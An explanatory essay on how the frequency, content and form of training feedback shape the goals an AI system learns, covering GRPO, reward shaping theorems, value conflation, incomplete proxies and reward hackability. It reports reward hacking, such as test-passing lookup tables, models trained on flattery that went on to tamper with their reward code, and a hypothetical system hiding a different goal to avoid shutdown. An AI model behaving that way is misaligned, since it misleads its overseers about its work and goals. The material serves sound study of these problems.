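# How the frequency and type of training feedback shape the goals an AI system learns

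## How training feedback changes a system, and what it means for the system to have a goal

Training feedback is the information that developers use to adjust an AI system's behaviour while it learns, such as the result of an automatic test, a person's rating or an example of a good answer. Developers choose this feedback with an intended goal in mind, which includes everything they want the system to pursue, even what they did not or could not measure. Trained systems do not always pursue that goal. A language model trained to write working programs may instead learn to write programs that pass the tests, and the difference can stay hidden until somebody uses the programs. The goal a system learns depends partly on how often the feedback arrives, what it can measure and what form it takes.

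### How a reward changes a policy

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm scores what a system does and uses the scores to adjust the system. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines the standard terms. A *policy* is the rule that determines a system's next action from what it has observed. In a large language model, which writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the policy is the network itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish, such as a game, a conversation or a try at a programming problem. A *reward* is a number for a single action or for the situation it leads to, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given point in the episode to its end. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount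 factor between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with a factor of 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away, which slightly favours the quicker route.

Rewards are *sparse* when they come rarely, typically once at the end of an episode, and *dense* when they come often, for individual steps or partial progress. *Reward shaping* means adding rewards for progress so that a system learns faster.

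Policy-gradient methods, the usual choice for language models, turn rewards into changes as follows. The current policy makes a batch of attempts. The algorithm computes a return for each and subtracts a baseline, roughly the return that one would expect from this policy on this task. What remains is the attempt's *advantage*. The algorithm then changes the policy's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, in the direction

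Δθ ∝ Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(attemptᵢ)

where θ stands for the parameters, Aᵢ for the advantage of the i-th attempt, π(attemptᵢ) for the probability that the policy gives to that attempt, and ∇ log π for the change in parameters that raises this probability fastest. A positive advantage moves the policy in that direction and a negative one moves it the opposite way, so above-average attempts become more likely. An attempt that the policy never makes adds no term to the sum, however good it would have been.

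The formula does not require the policy to perceive the reward. The 2022 essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* likens the process to breeding from dogs that sit on command, which eventually produces dogs that sit even if no dog ever gets a treat. The comparison is loose, since training adjusts one network rather than selecting among many, but it correctly places the reward outside the policy, in the procedure that changes it. The essay goes too far in holding that a model never sees reward. Developers can include past rewards in a policy's input, and a language model may have learned from its training text how such training works. Researchers dispute whether training therefore tends to produce *reward-seeking*, which is choosing actions for the score they would be expected to earn in training.

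### One coding task under two scoring rules

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a policy-gradient method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy makes several attempts at the same question. The advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the rewards spread). The full method also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference model.

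Suppose a model writes four programs, A to D, for one coding task, and we run five unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's output) on each. One scoring rule gives a program 1 if it passes all five tests and 0 otherwise. The other gives it the fraction of tests it passes.

| Program | Tests passed | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Partial-credit reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
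| A | 3 of 5 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.6 | −0.45 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.8 | +0.45 |
| C | 2 of 5 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.4 | −1.34 |
| D | 5 of 5 | 1 | +1.73 | 1.0 | +1.34 |

Under the all-or-nothing rule the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so D gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73. Under partial credit the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.224. (These standard deviations divide by four, the number of attempts, as in the formula in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026). Dividing by three, the other common convention, would shrink every advantage in the table by the same proportion.) Training discourages program B under the all-or-nothing rule and encourages it under partial credit, although the program and the tests are the same.

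Whether it is good to encourage B depends on how B works. If B is a sound program that mishandles empty input, partial credit rewards a partial solution that the model can improve on, while all-or-nothing scoring gives B no more credit than C. If B is a lookup table holding the expected outputs of four tests, partial credit makes lookup tables more likely. All-or-nothing scoring does not reliably prevent lookup tables, because one that covered all five tests would receive the full +1.73.

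Dividing by the standard deviation also gives questions unequal weight in training, depending on how widely their rewards spread. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias. With all-or-nothing rewards, a lone success among four attempts has an advantage of √3, about 1.73. Among 64 attempts, the number per question in *DeepSeekMath*'s training, the advantage would be √63, about 7.9. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success, whether it came from good reasoning or a flaw in the tests.

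When all attempts in a group score alike, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted the steps that did contribute in training with groups of eight, and found that hard prompts averaged 2.14 such steps per run and easy prompts 5.26. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's manual, Verma (2026) recommends partial credit when rewards stay at zero. Partial credit breaks the ties between attempts, but it carries the risk just described.

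Both scoring rules are *outcome feedback*, which scores only the final result. GRPO then gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a pointless detour in program D is rewarded as much as the line that solves the problem. *Process feedback* scores each step towards the result. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised step scores from its own step onwards, so a bad step lowers the advantage of tokens in that step and earlier ones, but not in later ones.

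### How often, what, and in what form

Replacing a single score at the end with a score for every step usually changes more than the frequency of feedback, because two other properties of the feedback tend to change too.

Feedback may not measure everything the designers want. Unit tests check a program's outputs on the inputs that somebody thought to include, but not whether the code is readable or safe. The measurable quantity that stands in for the intended goal is called a *proxy*. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe how people rewarded a policy for grabbing a ball with a claw, judging its success through a camera. The policy learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. Having the same people judge ten times as often through the same camera would not have fixed the problem.

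Feedback also varies in form. An automatic check produces a *verifiable reward*, for example by running unit tests or comparing an answer with a known one. A step score grades one move within a longer solution. A person can rate a single output or choose the better of two. Developers often use these judgements to train a *reward model*, which predicts how people would score outputs that nobody has looked at. A demonstration shows the system what to do, and a correction changes what it did. Verma divides the later training of language models into learning from demonstrations, from a learned judge of preferences and from a program. These forms contribute differently to the update. *DeepSeekMath* treats training on demonstrations as the case in which the number multiplying the gradient is always 1, so every token of the demonstration becomes more likely and no score can mark an attempt as bad.

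The three properties can vary separately. A developer can run the same test suite once at the end or after every edit, which changes only the frequency. A person and a test suite can each evaluate a finished program once but measure different things. But researchers who want denser rewards often have to change what the reward measures. Murphy describes a reward of 1 for reaching a goal state and 0 otherwise, and a dense alternative that is based on similarity to the goal, such as the similarity between a network's encoding of the current camera image and its encoding of a sentence describing the goal. The dense reward can come at every step, but it also measures similarity to the goal rather than whether the system reached it, and a learned model computes it instead of a simple check. If the system began pursuing something new after this switch, a developer could not tell which of the changes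 was responsible.

### Goals as predictions about behaviour

To compare what different kinds of feedback produce, we define a *learned goal* as the outcome that best predicts a trained system's choices in situations unlike its training. This definition describes behaviour and makes no claim about an inner mechanism. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also defines goals by behaviour. It counts a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view the system as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the system represents the goal or has anything like a desire for it.

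The definition refers to new situations because training behaviour nearly always fits several goals. Shah and colleagues explain that two settings of a network's parameters can both score well on the training data but differ elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting values, and on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others. In the platform game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so heading for the coin and heading right earned the same reward. More training on the same levels could not have distinguished the two goals. As an extreme case, Shah and colleagues imagine two systems that behave identically in training, one that does its task as intended and another that has a different goal but expects to be shut down if it misbehaves.

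Ngo and colleagues use a stronger notion, in which a policy has internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to certain favoured outcomes. Establishing that a system has such goals would let us say more about what it would do in untested circumstances. But this requires evidence from inside the network, and they described how far networks without an explicit planning component work this way as an open question. The behavioural notion is easier to test, but it depends on the situations tested, so a system can have one learned goal in one set of new situations and a different one in another.

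### Incorrect feedback and ambiguous feedback

A learned goal can differ from the intended one because the feedback rewards the wrong thing, or because it rewards the right thing but is consistent with several goals. For example, a hospital might train a robot cart to take blood samples to the laboratory, but reward it whenever a sensor at the laboratory door detects it. The cart could then learn to roll up to the sensor and leave with the samples still on board. This is *specification gaming*: earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Researchers who work on language models call it *reward hacking*, and call a single instance a reward hack. The fault is in the scoring, and anyone who counted the delivered samples during training would notice.

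Now suppose that laboratory staff confirm each delivery without error, and that the laboratory happens to have a blue door in every building used for training. In a new hospital, the pharmacy has the blue door, and the cart steers round beds and visitors and delivers the blood there. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though the training reward was correct. Including a training building with a green laboratory door might have prevented this, but better scoring would not have.

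The definition requires competence. If the cart had jammed against a wall in the new building, Shah and colleagues would call that a failure of capability. They show the difference with an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. It learned to follow a partner who knew the order. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it still followed the partner and did far worse than a policy acting at random. The agent's input included its past rewards throughout, so observing a reward is evidently not enough to make a policy pursue it.

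The two failures are hard to tell apart when nobody knows how the feedback would have scored a behaviour. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If such questions hardly came up in training, then "give an informative answer" was one of the goals that fitted the feedback, and the case is goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might well have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback itself was wrong. One of the model's developers guessed that the raters had been divided. Shah and colleagues don't decide between the two explanations.

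Both failures can also happen in one system, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an experiment in which language models were trained in settings that rewarded minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The models occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their reward. The flattery was rewarded because the scoring was flawed, but the tampering came from how the models generalised, which no inspection of the original scoring rule would have revealed.

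### Kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on how feedback shapes learned goals. Theorems hold wherever their assumptions do, but those assumptions seldom fit a large network. For example, a theorem may assume a world small enough to list in full, or training that runs until the policy is optimal. In arguments about selection, researchers infer from how training works which motivations it should favour. These arguments extend to systems that nobody has built, but they can contain errors that are hard to notice. With small agents in games and mazes, researchers can change one property of the feedback, hold the others fixed and test the result in as many new situations as they like, though it is uncertain how much carries over to larger systems. Experiments on language models come closer to the systems people use, but these models already have knowledge and habits from earlier training,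 so the feedback under study is only one influence among several. Observation of production systems shows what happens at full scale, but developers change many things at once and publish only some of them, so it is hard to trace a behaviour to the feedback that caused it.

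## Theorems on frequent and rare rewards

Several theorems describe how reward shaping affects the *optimal* policy, the one with the highest expected return. The most important factor in them is whether an agent can collect the same reward repeatedly.

### A bonus for every step forward

An agent starts in a corridor, four steps from a goal. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. Walking straight to the goal has a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73, because the reward comes on the fourth step and is therefore discounted three times.

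Suppose a developer adds a bonus of 0.5 for every step forward. Walking to the goal now earns 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) + 0.729, or about 2.45. An agent that paces forever, stepping forward and then back, earns 0.5 on every other step, for a total of 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.63. Even on the square beside the goal, turning back to pace earns about 2.37, while stepping onto the goal earns 1.5 and ends the episode. The optimal policy under this reward therefore walks to within one step of the goal and paces there. Trained agents have found loops of this kind in games and simulators.

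### Rewards that cancel along a path

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without this side effect. The developer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a path through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted extras add up to

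[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every other term between the two ends. If the potential is zero where the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same holds for a path that never ends, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γᵀ approaches zero. Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem, that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

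If the potential in the corridor is −0.5 times the distance to the goal, it rises from −2 at the start to 0 at the goal. The first step forward then gives a reward of 0.9 × (−1.5) + 2 = 0.65, and stepping back gives −0.3.

| Behaviour | Goal reward only | With 0.5 per forward step | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 0.73 | 2.45 | 2.73 |
| Pace at the start for ever | 0 | 2.63 | 2.00 |
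| Walk up to the goal and pace beside it | 0 | 3.08 | 2.00 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

With the potential, every behaviour gains exactly 2, including standing still, and finishing keeps its original lead of 0.73.

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give two conditions that a developer could easily break. The discount in F must match the discount in the return, and the potential must be zero when the episode ends. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 if a reviewer accepts its final program, with no discounting, and the potential is the fraction of visible tests that the current program passes. If the developer leaves the potential at that fraction when the episode ends, the extra rewards add up to the final fraction minus the starting one. The agent then has an incentive to pass the visible tests whether or not the reviewer accepts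 the program. If the developer sets the final potential to zero, the last step cancels whatever extra reward the agent gained along the way.

This kind of shaping can therefore benefit only algorithms that credit steps separately. For example, it has no effect in GRPO with outcome feedback if all attempts start from the same prompt and there is no discounting. The shaping then adds the same constant to every total reward, and subtracting the group's average removes it.

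The ideal potential is the optimal value V*(s), the highest expected return obtainable from state s. In the corridor, V* rises from 0.729 at the start to 1 beside the goal. With V* as the potential, each step forward gives a total reward of exactly 0 and each step back gives a negative one, so an agent could choose correctly by comparing immediate rewards. But a developer who knew V* would already have solved the task, so Ng and colleagues constructed approximate potentials from the distance to the goal and from subgoals.

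The 1999 paper *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse. Without assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than adding a difference of potentials or rescaling all rewards by a positive factor may make a suboptimal policy optimal. In the undiscounted case, if a bonus is not a difference of potentials, then its total around some loop is not zero, or its totals along two routes between the same states differ. Either discrepancy can determine which policy is optimal in some environment.

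A bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment. In the corridor, walking to the goal remains optimal if the bonus for each forward step is below about 0.27. At a discount factor of 0.99, however, that limit falls to about 0.02, because an agent that gives more weight to distant rewards gains more from pacing. A developer has to know these facts about the environment to use such a bonus safely, but doesn't need them for the potential-based form.

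### When step rewards favour the right actions

Wu and colleagues give an exact condition for step rewards in general, whether or not they come from a potential. Let h be a history, meaning everything the agent has seen and done so far in the episode. Let A_out(h) be the set of actions that allow the best expected final result if the agent continues as well as possible. Let A_step(h) be the set of actions that allow the highest expected total of step rewards from that point on. Every policy that is optimal for the step rewards is also optimal for the final result if and only if

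A_step(h) ⊆ A_out(h) at every history h.

The proof is short. If an action in A_step(h) lies outside A_out(h), then some policy that is optimal for the step rewards will choose it. If no such action exists at any history, every policy that is optimal for the step rewards chooses only actions in A_out(h). Step rewards that rate a good and a bad action equally also violate the condition, because an optimal policy may pick either.

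The condition concerns totals, so a step score can be wrong without doing harm. Suppose a grader gives a model 0.3 for a tidy but useless lemma and 0.2 for one that the proof needs. The model still does best by writing the needed lemma if that lemma leads to more than 0.1 in additional step rewards later. A grader could also score each step sensibly but still favour a bad plan, for example by rewarding every small correct step in a proof that never ends. Wu and colleagues also prove that the optimal actions stay optimal if the step-reward total for each action differs from its outcome value by less than half the gap between the best outcome and the next best.

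The same test explains the corridor example. A bonus of 0.25 passes, although it does not come from a potential. A bonus of 0.5 fails on the square beside the goal, where the step rewards favour turning back. The test is hard to apply to a large task because it requires knowing which actions are best for the final result, and a developer who knew that would have little need for step rewards.

### Rewarding an agent for being in a promising position

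As a potential, V* is safe because it enters as a difference: the agent gains by moving to a better position and pays that gain back if it leaves. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied what happens when value leaks into the reward itself, so that an agent earns something simply for being in a promising position. They judge a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run. In this setting V*(s) is the total by which an optimal agent starting in s is expected to exceed its own long-run average. They say that a proxy reward r̂ *conflates* the true reward r with value if

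c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*

for some c > 0, some constant k and some β above 0 and at most 1. The constants c and k only allow for rescaling and shifting, neither of which affects the ranking of policies. β is the degree of conflation, the weight that value has in the mixture.

Their example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the intermediate state (the "instrumental goal") gives −1, and the terminal goal gives a large reward M. The agent can stay or move in the common and intermediate states. Moving out of the common state succeeds with a small probability ε, while moving out of the intermediate state always leads to the terminal goal. From the terminal goal, the agent always returns to the common state. An analogy is a salesperson who waits for a lead, puts effort into a pitch and closes a sale.

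Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. The intended policy always moves. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state and one in each of the other two. It earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the proxy pays 5 in the intermediate state and agrees with the true reward elsewhere. The intended cycle then earns 105 under the proxy, or about 1.03 per step, while an agent that stays in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The proxy-optimal policy therefore goes to the intermediate state and stays there. Its true average reward is −1, the worst any policy can get.

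This proxy meets the exact definition of a slight conflation. V* is about 97.1 higher in the intermediate state than in the common state, and about 99.0 higher at the terminal goal, so β is about 0.06. A smaller β would still cause the failure, because the optimal policy changes once the proxy's reward in the intermediate state exceeds about 0.99, which corresponds to a β of about 0.02.

Theorem 1 generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation β*, however small, every policy that is optimal for the proxy has a true average reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. In a fixed environment, a small enough β does no harm, but no β is small enough to be harmless for every M and ε. The proof uses an M above 9/β*² and an ε below β*/3, so a β* of 0.06 would mean an M above 2,500. The failure can begin at a much smaller M, as the example with M = 100 shows.

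Marklund and colleagues proved this only for the three-state example. They expect the same problem wherever an agent cannot often revisit high-reward states but can often occupy promising states whose reward is well below average. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A reward function learned from therapists' choices might reward the AI for getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, because this is a step towards a cure. A cured patient leaves and provides no further reward, so the AI could get the most reward by producing one-minute successes indefinitely.

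### How comparisons turn value into reward

Conflation can occur even if nobody adds a bonus. In a common method of learning a reward function, people see two short segments of behaviour and say which they prefer. The algorithm then fits a reward function, assuming that people prefer the segment with the higher total reward. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that people also consider where a segment ends, and so judge it by the reward along the way plus the value of its final state.

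When two one-step segments begin in the same state, that state contributes equally to both, so the person's preference depends only on the difference in value between the two final states. The fitting procedure has no term for value, so it attributes that difference to reward. By Theorem 2, the fitted reward equals the person's value function plus a constant, given unlimited comparisons of this type that link all the states to one another. If the person's value function is the optimal one, the conflation is complete, with β equal to 1.

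Theorem 3 applies the result to the three-state example. The proxy-optimal policy again gets a true average of −1 whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε is 0.01. With M at 100 and the common state set to zero, the fitted reward gives about 97.1 per step for staying in the intermediate state and 1.9 per step for the intended cycle. The person liked the intermediate state because a competent agent would go on from there to the terminal goal, but an agent trained on the fitted reward no longer has a reason to do so.

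The theorem assumes that raters know the exact value of every state and compare single steps. Marklund and colleagues say that with longer segments, the procedure recovers a mixture of reward and value. They also concede that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their formula exactly. Still, the mechanism requires only that raters look ahead and that the fitting procedure ignores this. A developer who switches from an end-of-task score to a reward model trained on comparisons of partial attempts can therefore introduce frequent rewards for progress that nobody chose and that are not constrained to be differences in a potential.

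### How much data a final score needs

Step scores also cost more to collect, which raises the question of how much a developer loses by doing without them. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, answered it for the case in which step scores and final scores measure the same thing. Their learner has a fixed set of recorded attempts, each with only a total score. It searches a class of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards, added up along each attempt, best match the recorded totals. With probability at least 1 − δ, the return that this fitted reward predicts for any policy π differs from the true return by no more than a constant times

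H^(3/2) · √( C · log(N/δ) / n )

where H is the number of steps in an attempt, n the number of recorded attempts, N the number of candidate reward functions and C a measure of how well the data cover the behaviour of π. The learner can then fill in the missing step scores on a second batch of attempts and run any algorithm that needs them, at the price of this additional error. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback is no harder to learn from than process feedback, statistically speaking, "up to polynomial factors in horizon". If process feedback works better in practice, they suspect the algorithms.

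C is the largest ratio between how often π takes an action in some state and how often the recorded attempts do. This is surprising because one might expect the data to need to cover whole attempts, not just single actions. Suppose an attempt has 20 steps with two options each, the recorded choices are random, and the state is just the step number. A policy that always makes the same sequence of choices takes each of its actions twice as often as that action appears in the data, so C is 2, even though the whole sequence is about a million times rarer in the data than under the policy.

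Language models benefit less from this. A language model's state is all the text so far, so the state before the last token identifies the whole attempt except for that token. Covering every state and action is therefore as demanding as covering every attempt. The comparison between the two kinds of feedback still holds, since methods that use step scores generally rely on the same coverage, but the guarantee becomes weak for both. The polynomial factors can also be large. If attempts grow from 10 steps to 100 and everything else stays equal, keeping the bound constant takes a thousand times as many attempts.

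The theorem also assumes that the data come from a fixed policy, that the total score is exactly the sum of the true step rewards, and that the true reward function is among the candidates. The assumption about sums limits the theorem's use for judging step-by-step grading. If the only true reward is for a correct final answer, we can validly divide the total by giving zero to every step but the last. This division satisfies the theorem but doesn't show which lines of reasoning were sound. A person who marks each line as right or wrong provides a different measurement, which the comparison leaves out.

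Jia and colleagues have a more practical result for developers who can restart a task from intermediate points or who have an automatic verifier. They prove that any policy's advantage function can safely be used as a step reward, but that using its Q-function may lead to a suboptimal policy. The Q-function is the expected return after taking an action and then following the policy. The advantage function subtracts the return expected before the action, so it rewards a step for improving the expected return, while the Q-function also rewards the agent for already being in a good state. This difference follows from the potential-based theorem, because the advantage is the ordinary reward plus the expected value of F, with the policy's own value function as the potential.

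### From optimal policies to trained networks

These results concern policies that are optimal for a stated reward, or reward estimates that a learner could use to look for such a policy. Training usually stops before a network reaches an optimum, and until then, rewards with the same optimal policy can have very different effects on what the network learns. Suppose the goal in the corridor is behind a locked door and the key is two steps behind the start. The potential-based theorem still holds, so the optimal policy fetches the key. But with a potential of −0.5 times the distance to the goal, the first step towards the key gives a reward of −0.25, while the first step towards the door gives 0.65. A network that has not yet learned that fetching the key leads to more reward later may well move towards the door.

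Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, measured how much learning speed can vary between reward functions with the same optimal policy. They generated about ten million random reward functions for a small grid world, kept the 5,000 whose optimal policy was the intended one, and trained agents on these with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state. How often the agents preferred the intended action during 10,000 steps varied widely between reward functions. More frequent rewards sometimes slowed learning. In a chain of 60 states where every step gave a reward of −1, raising the reward to −0.7 at each of 19 evenly spaced subgoals made learning slower than leaving the subgoals unmarked. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based rewards only marginally sped up learning on a humanoid robot, though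 they were much less sensitive than ordinary shaping to the scale of the reward terms.

Wu and colleagues tested directly whether trained networks follow the ordering condition. Their networks had to identify a hidden target by consulting tools with known costs and error rates, a task small enough to compute the best policy exactly. An automatic grader rewarded progress at each step, and a setting between 0 and 1 determined how much later progress counted towards the current action. The step rewards favoured the choices of a planner that looks one step ahead when the setting was 0, and those of a planner that considers the whole task when it was 1. The trained networks were then tested on histories where the two planners disagree. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the networks switched from resembling the one-step planner to resembling the whole-task planner. In the same range, histories that satisfied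 the ordering condition came to outnumber those that violated it. Violations disappeared between 0.90 and 0.95, and the networks' behaviour hardly changed above that range. This is good evidence that the optimal policy under a reward can be used to predict what a network learns, at least for small structured tasks with hand-written graders.

However, the test histories came from the same family of tasks as the training, and a learned goal is about what a system does outside that family. If the corridor's goal is always at the right-hand end during training, "walk to the goal" and "walk right" are both optimal, as in CoinRun, and potential-based shaping keeps both optimal. If someone then moves the goal to the left-hand end, none of these theorems determines which way the trained network will walk.

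## Theory of what feedback can measure and what it leaves undetermined

The theorems on shaping assume that the true reward is known and describe what happens when a developer adds to it. Developers seldom have the true reward, but they can measure part of what they want or infer a reward from people's judgements. This section covers what happens to the things that the feedback does not measure, and which goals would remain possible even after unlimited feedback of a given type.

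### Effort moves to the rewarded task

Economists encountered the problem of partial measurement when studying employee pay. When American schools considered paying teachers by their students' test scores, supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills, which standardised tests do not measure. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks and for whom the burden of work depends only on total effort. More effort on one task makes further effort on the others more burdensome, so a bonus for one task draws effort away from the rest.

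Suppose a worker divides one unit of effort between a measured good *a* and an unmeasured good *b*, and the employer's value is √*a* + √*b*, so each good has diminishing returns. If the employer rewards only *a*, the worker sets *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, for a value of 1.0. An even split would give 2√0.5, or about 1.41. Measuring *a* more often or more precisely would recover none of the difference, but even a weak reward for *b* recovers some. If the worker maximises √*a* + 0.1√*b*, about 1% of the effort goes to *b* and the value rises to 1.09. Raising the weight on *b* to 0.5 raises its share of effort to 20% and the value to 1.34.

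A bonus may also make people work harder overall, but in this example a bonus for a would have to double the worker's total effort to match the even split, since √2 is also about 1.41.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer could reward something measurable. In their example, a homeowner can easily check whether a building contractor finishes on time, but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the contractor will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the homeowner asks. They also assume that the job is worth nothing if the contractor neglects the unmeasured part. Any bonus for punctuality then makes the job worthless, because the contractor moves all the effort to punctuality. The conclusion changes if the tasks complement each other. For example, if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order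 thinking, a bonus for the first also encourages the second.

Unlike a wage, a training reward changes the policy it is applied to. The closest equivalent to a fixed wage is leaving a behaviour as earlier training shaped it. A language model trained on people's programs may already write fairly readable code, and rewarding it for passing tests could make its code less readable if readability and passing tests conflict. An agent that starts out acting randomly has no previously learned behaviour to lose.

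### How much an incomplete proxy can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied how much utility a person can lose when a system maximises an incomplete proxy for it. In their model, the person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes. If the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there, because otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly, which would let it raise one that the proxy includes.

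They illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes. None can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. If these two start at 3 each and the other two at about 6.4 each, utility starts at 18.8. As the system raises revenue and engagement quality at the expense of diversity and well-being, utility rises to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero. A developer who checked only the early stages would have seen the proxy and utility rise together.

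In the example with √a + √b, the loss could not exceed 0.41, because b could not fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which the loss has no limit. Pushing any attribute far enough in either direction must make the state infeasible or reduce its utility below any given level. (Formally, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set.) An omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually reduces utility to any given level, however low.

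These conditions can fail. If utility is a + b and the constraint is a + b ≤ 1, a system rewarded for a can raise it indefinitely while lowering b by the same amount, and utility stays at 1. This cannot happen if utility and the constraint are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, raising an attribute always uses at least a fixed positive amount of the constraint per unit, and returns diminish, with the utility gained per unit of constraint shrinking towards zero as the attribute grows.

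Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied two remedies. The system could hold every omitted attribute constant, but that is hard to build when nobody has a full list of the attributes. Or the developer could revise the proxy as the world changes, always including the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of constraint. In the recommendation example, revenue at first gives about twice as much as diversity, so it belongs in the proxy. Once all four attributes are at 5, the developer should change the proxy or stop. Revising the proxy guarantees improvement only if the system neither wastes resources nor moves too far between revisions. Frequent feedback helps because each round can change what the proxy measures.

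### Why almost every proxy can mislead

A developer might still hope for a proxy that is incomplete but never misleading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea precise. Two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If there is no such pair of policies, the rewards are *unhackable*. One reward may then be indifferent where the other has a preference, but they never rank two policies in opposite orders.

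Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The size of the differences in value also matters. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally is unhackable, but if the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone.

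If the robot can act at random, it could clean only the attic, half the time, which earns an average of 0.5 under both the true reward and the proxy that counts the attic and bedroom. Or it could always clean only the kitchen, which earns 1 under the true reward but 0 under the proxy. The proxy was safe for a robot that couldn't act at random, but it now ranks these two policies in the wrong order.

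Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is indifferent between all policies. This follows because expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. Suppose two rewards are unhackable, so that no change of policy raises one return while lowering the other, and neither is indifferent between all policies. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and another is worst under both. A mixture of the two follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise, choosing before each episode. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise steadily from their lowest to their highest value. Any other policy π therefore ties with the mixture at some λ = α under the first reward and at some λ = β under the second. If α and β differed, the mixture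 with λ halfway between them would beat π under one reward and lose to it under the other. So α and β are equal for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

The result still holds when restricted to the set of all policies within some small distance of optimal, or to the set of all nearly deterministic policies. A useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies, but developers can't count on this exception when training a language model, because training adjusts token probabilities continuously.

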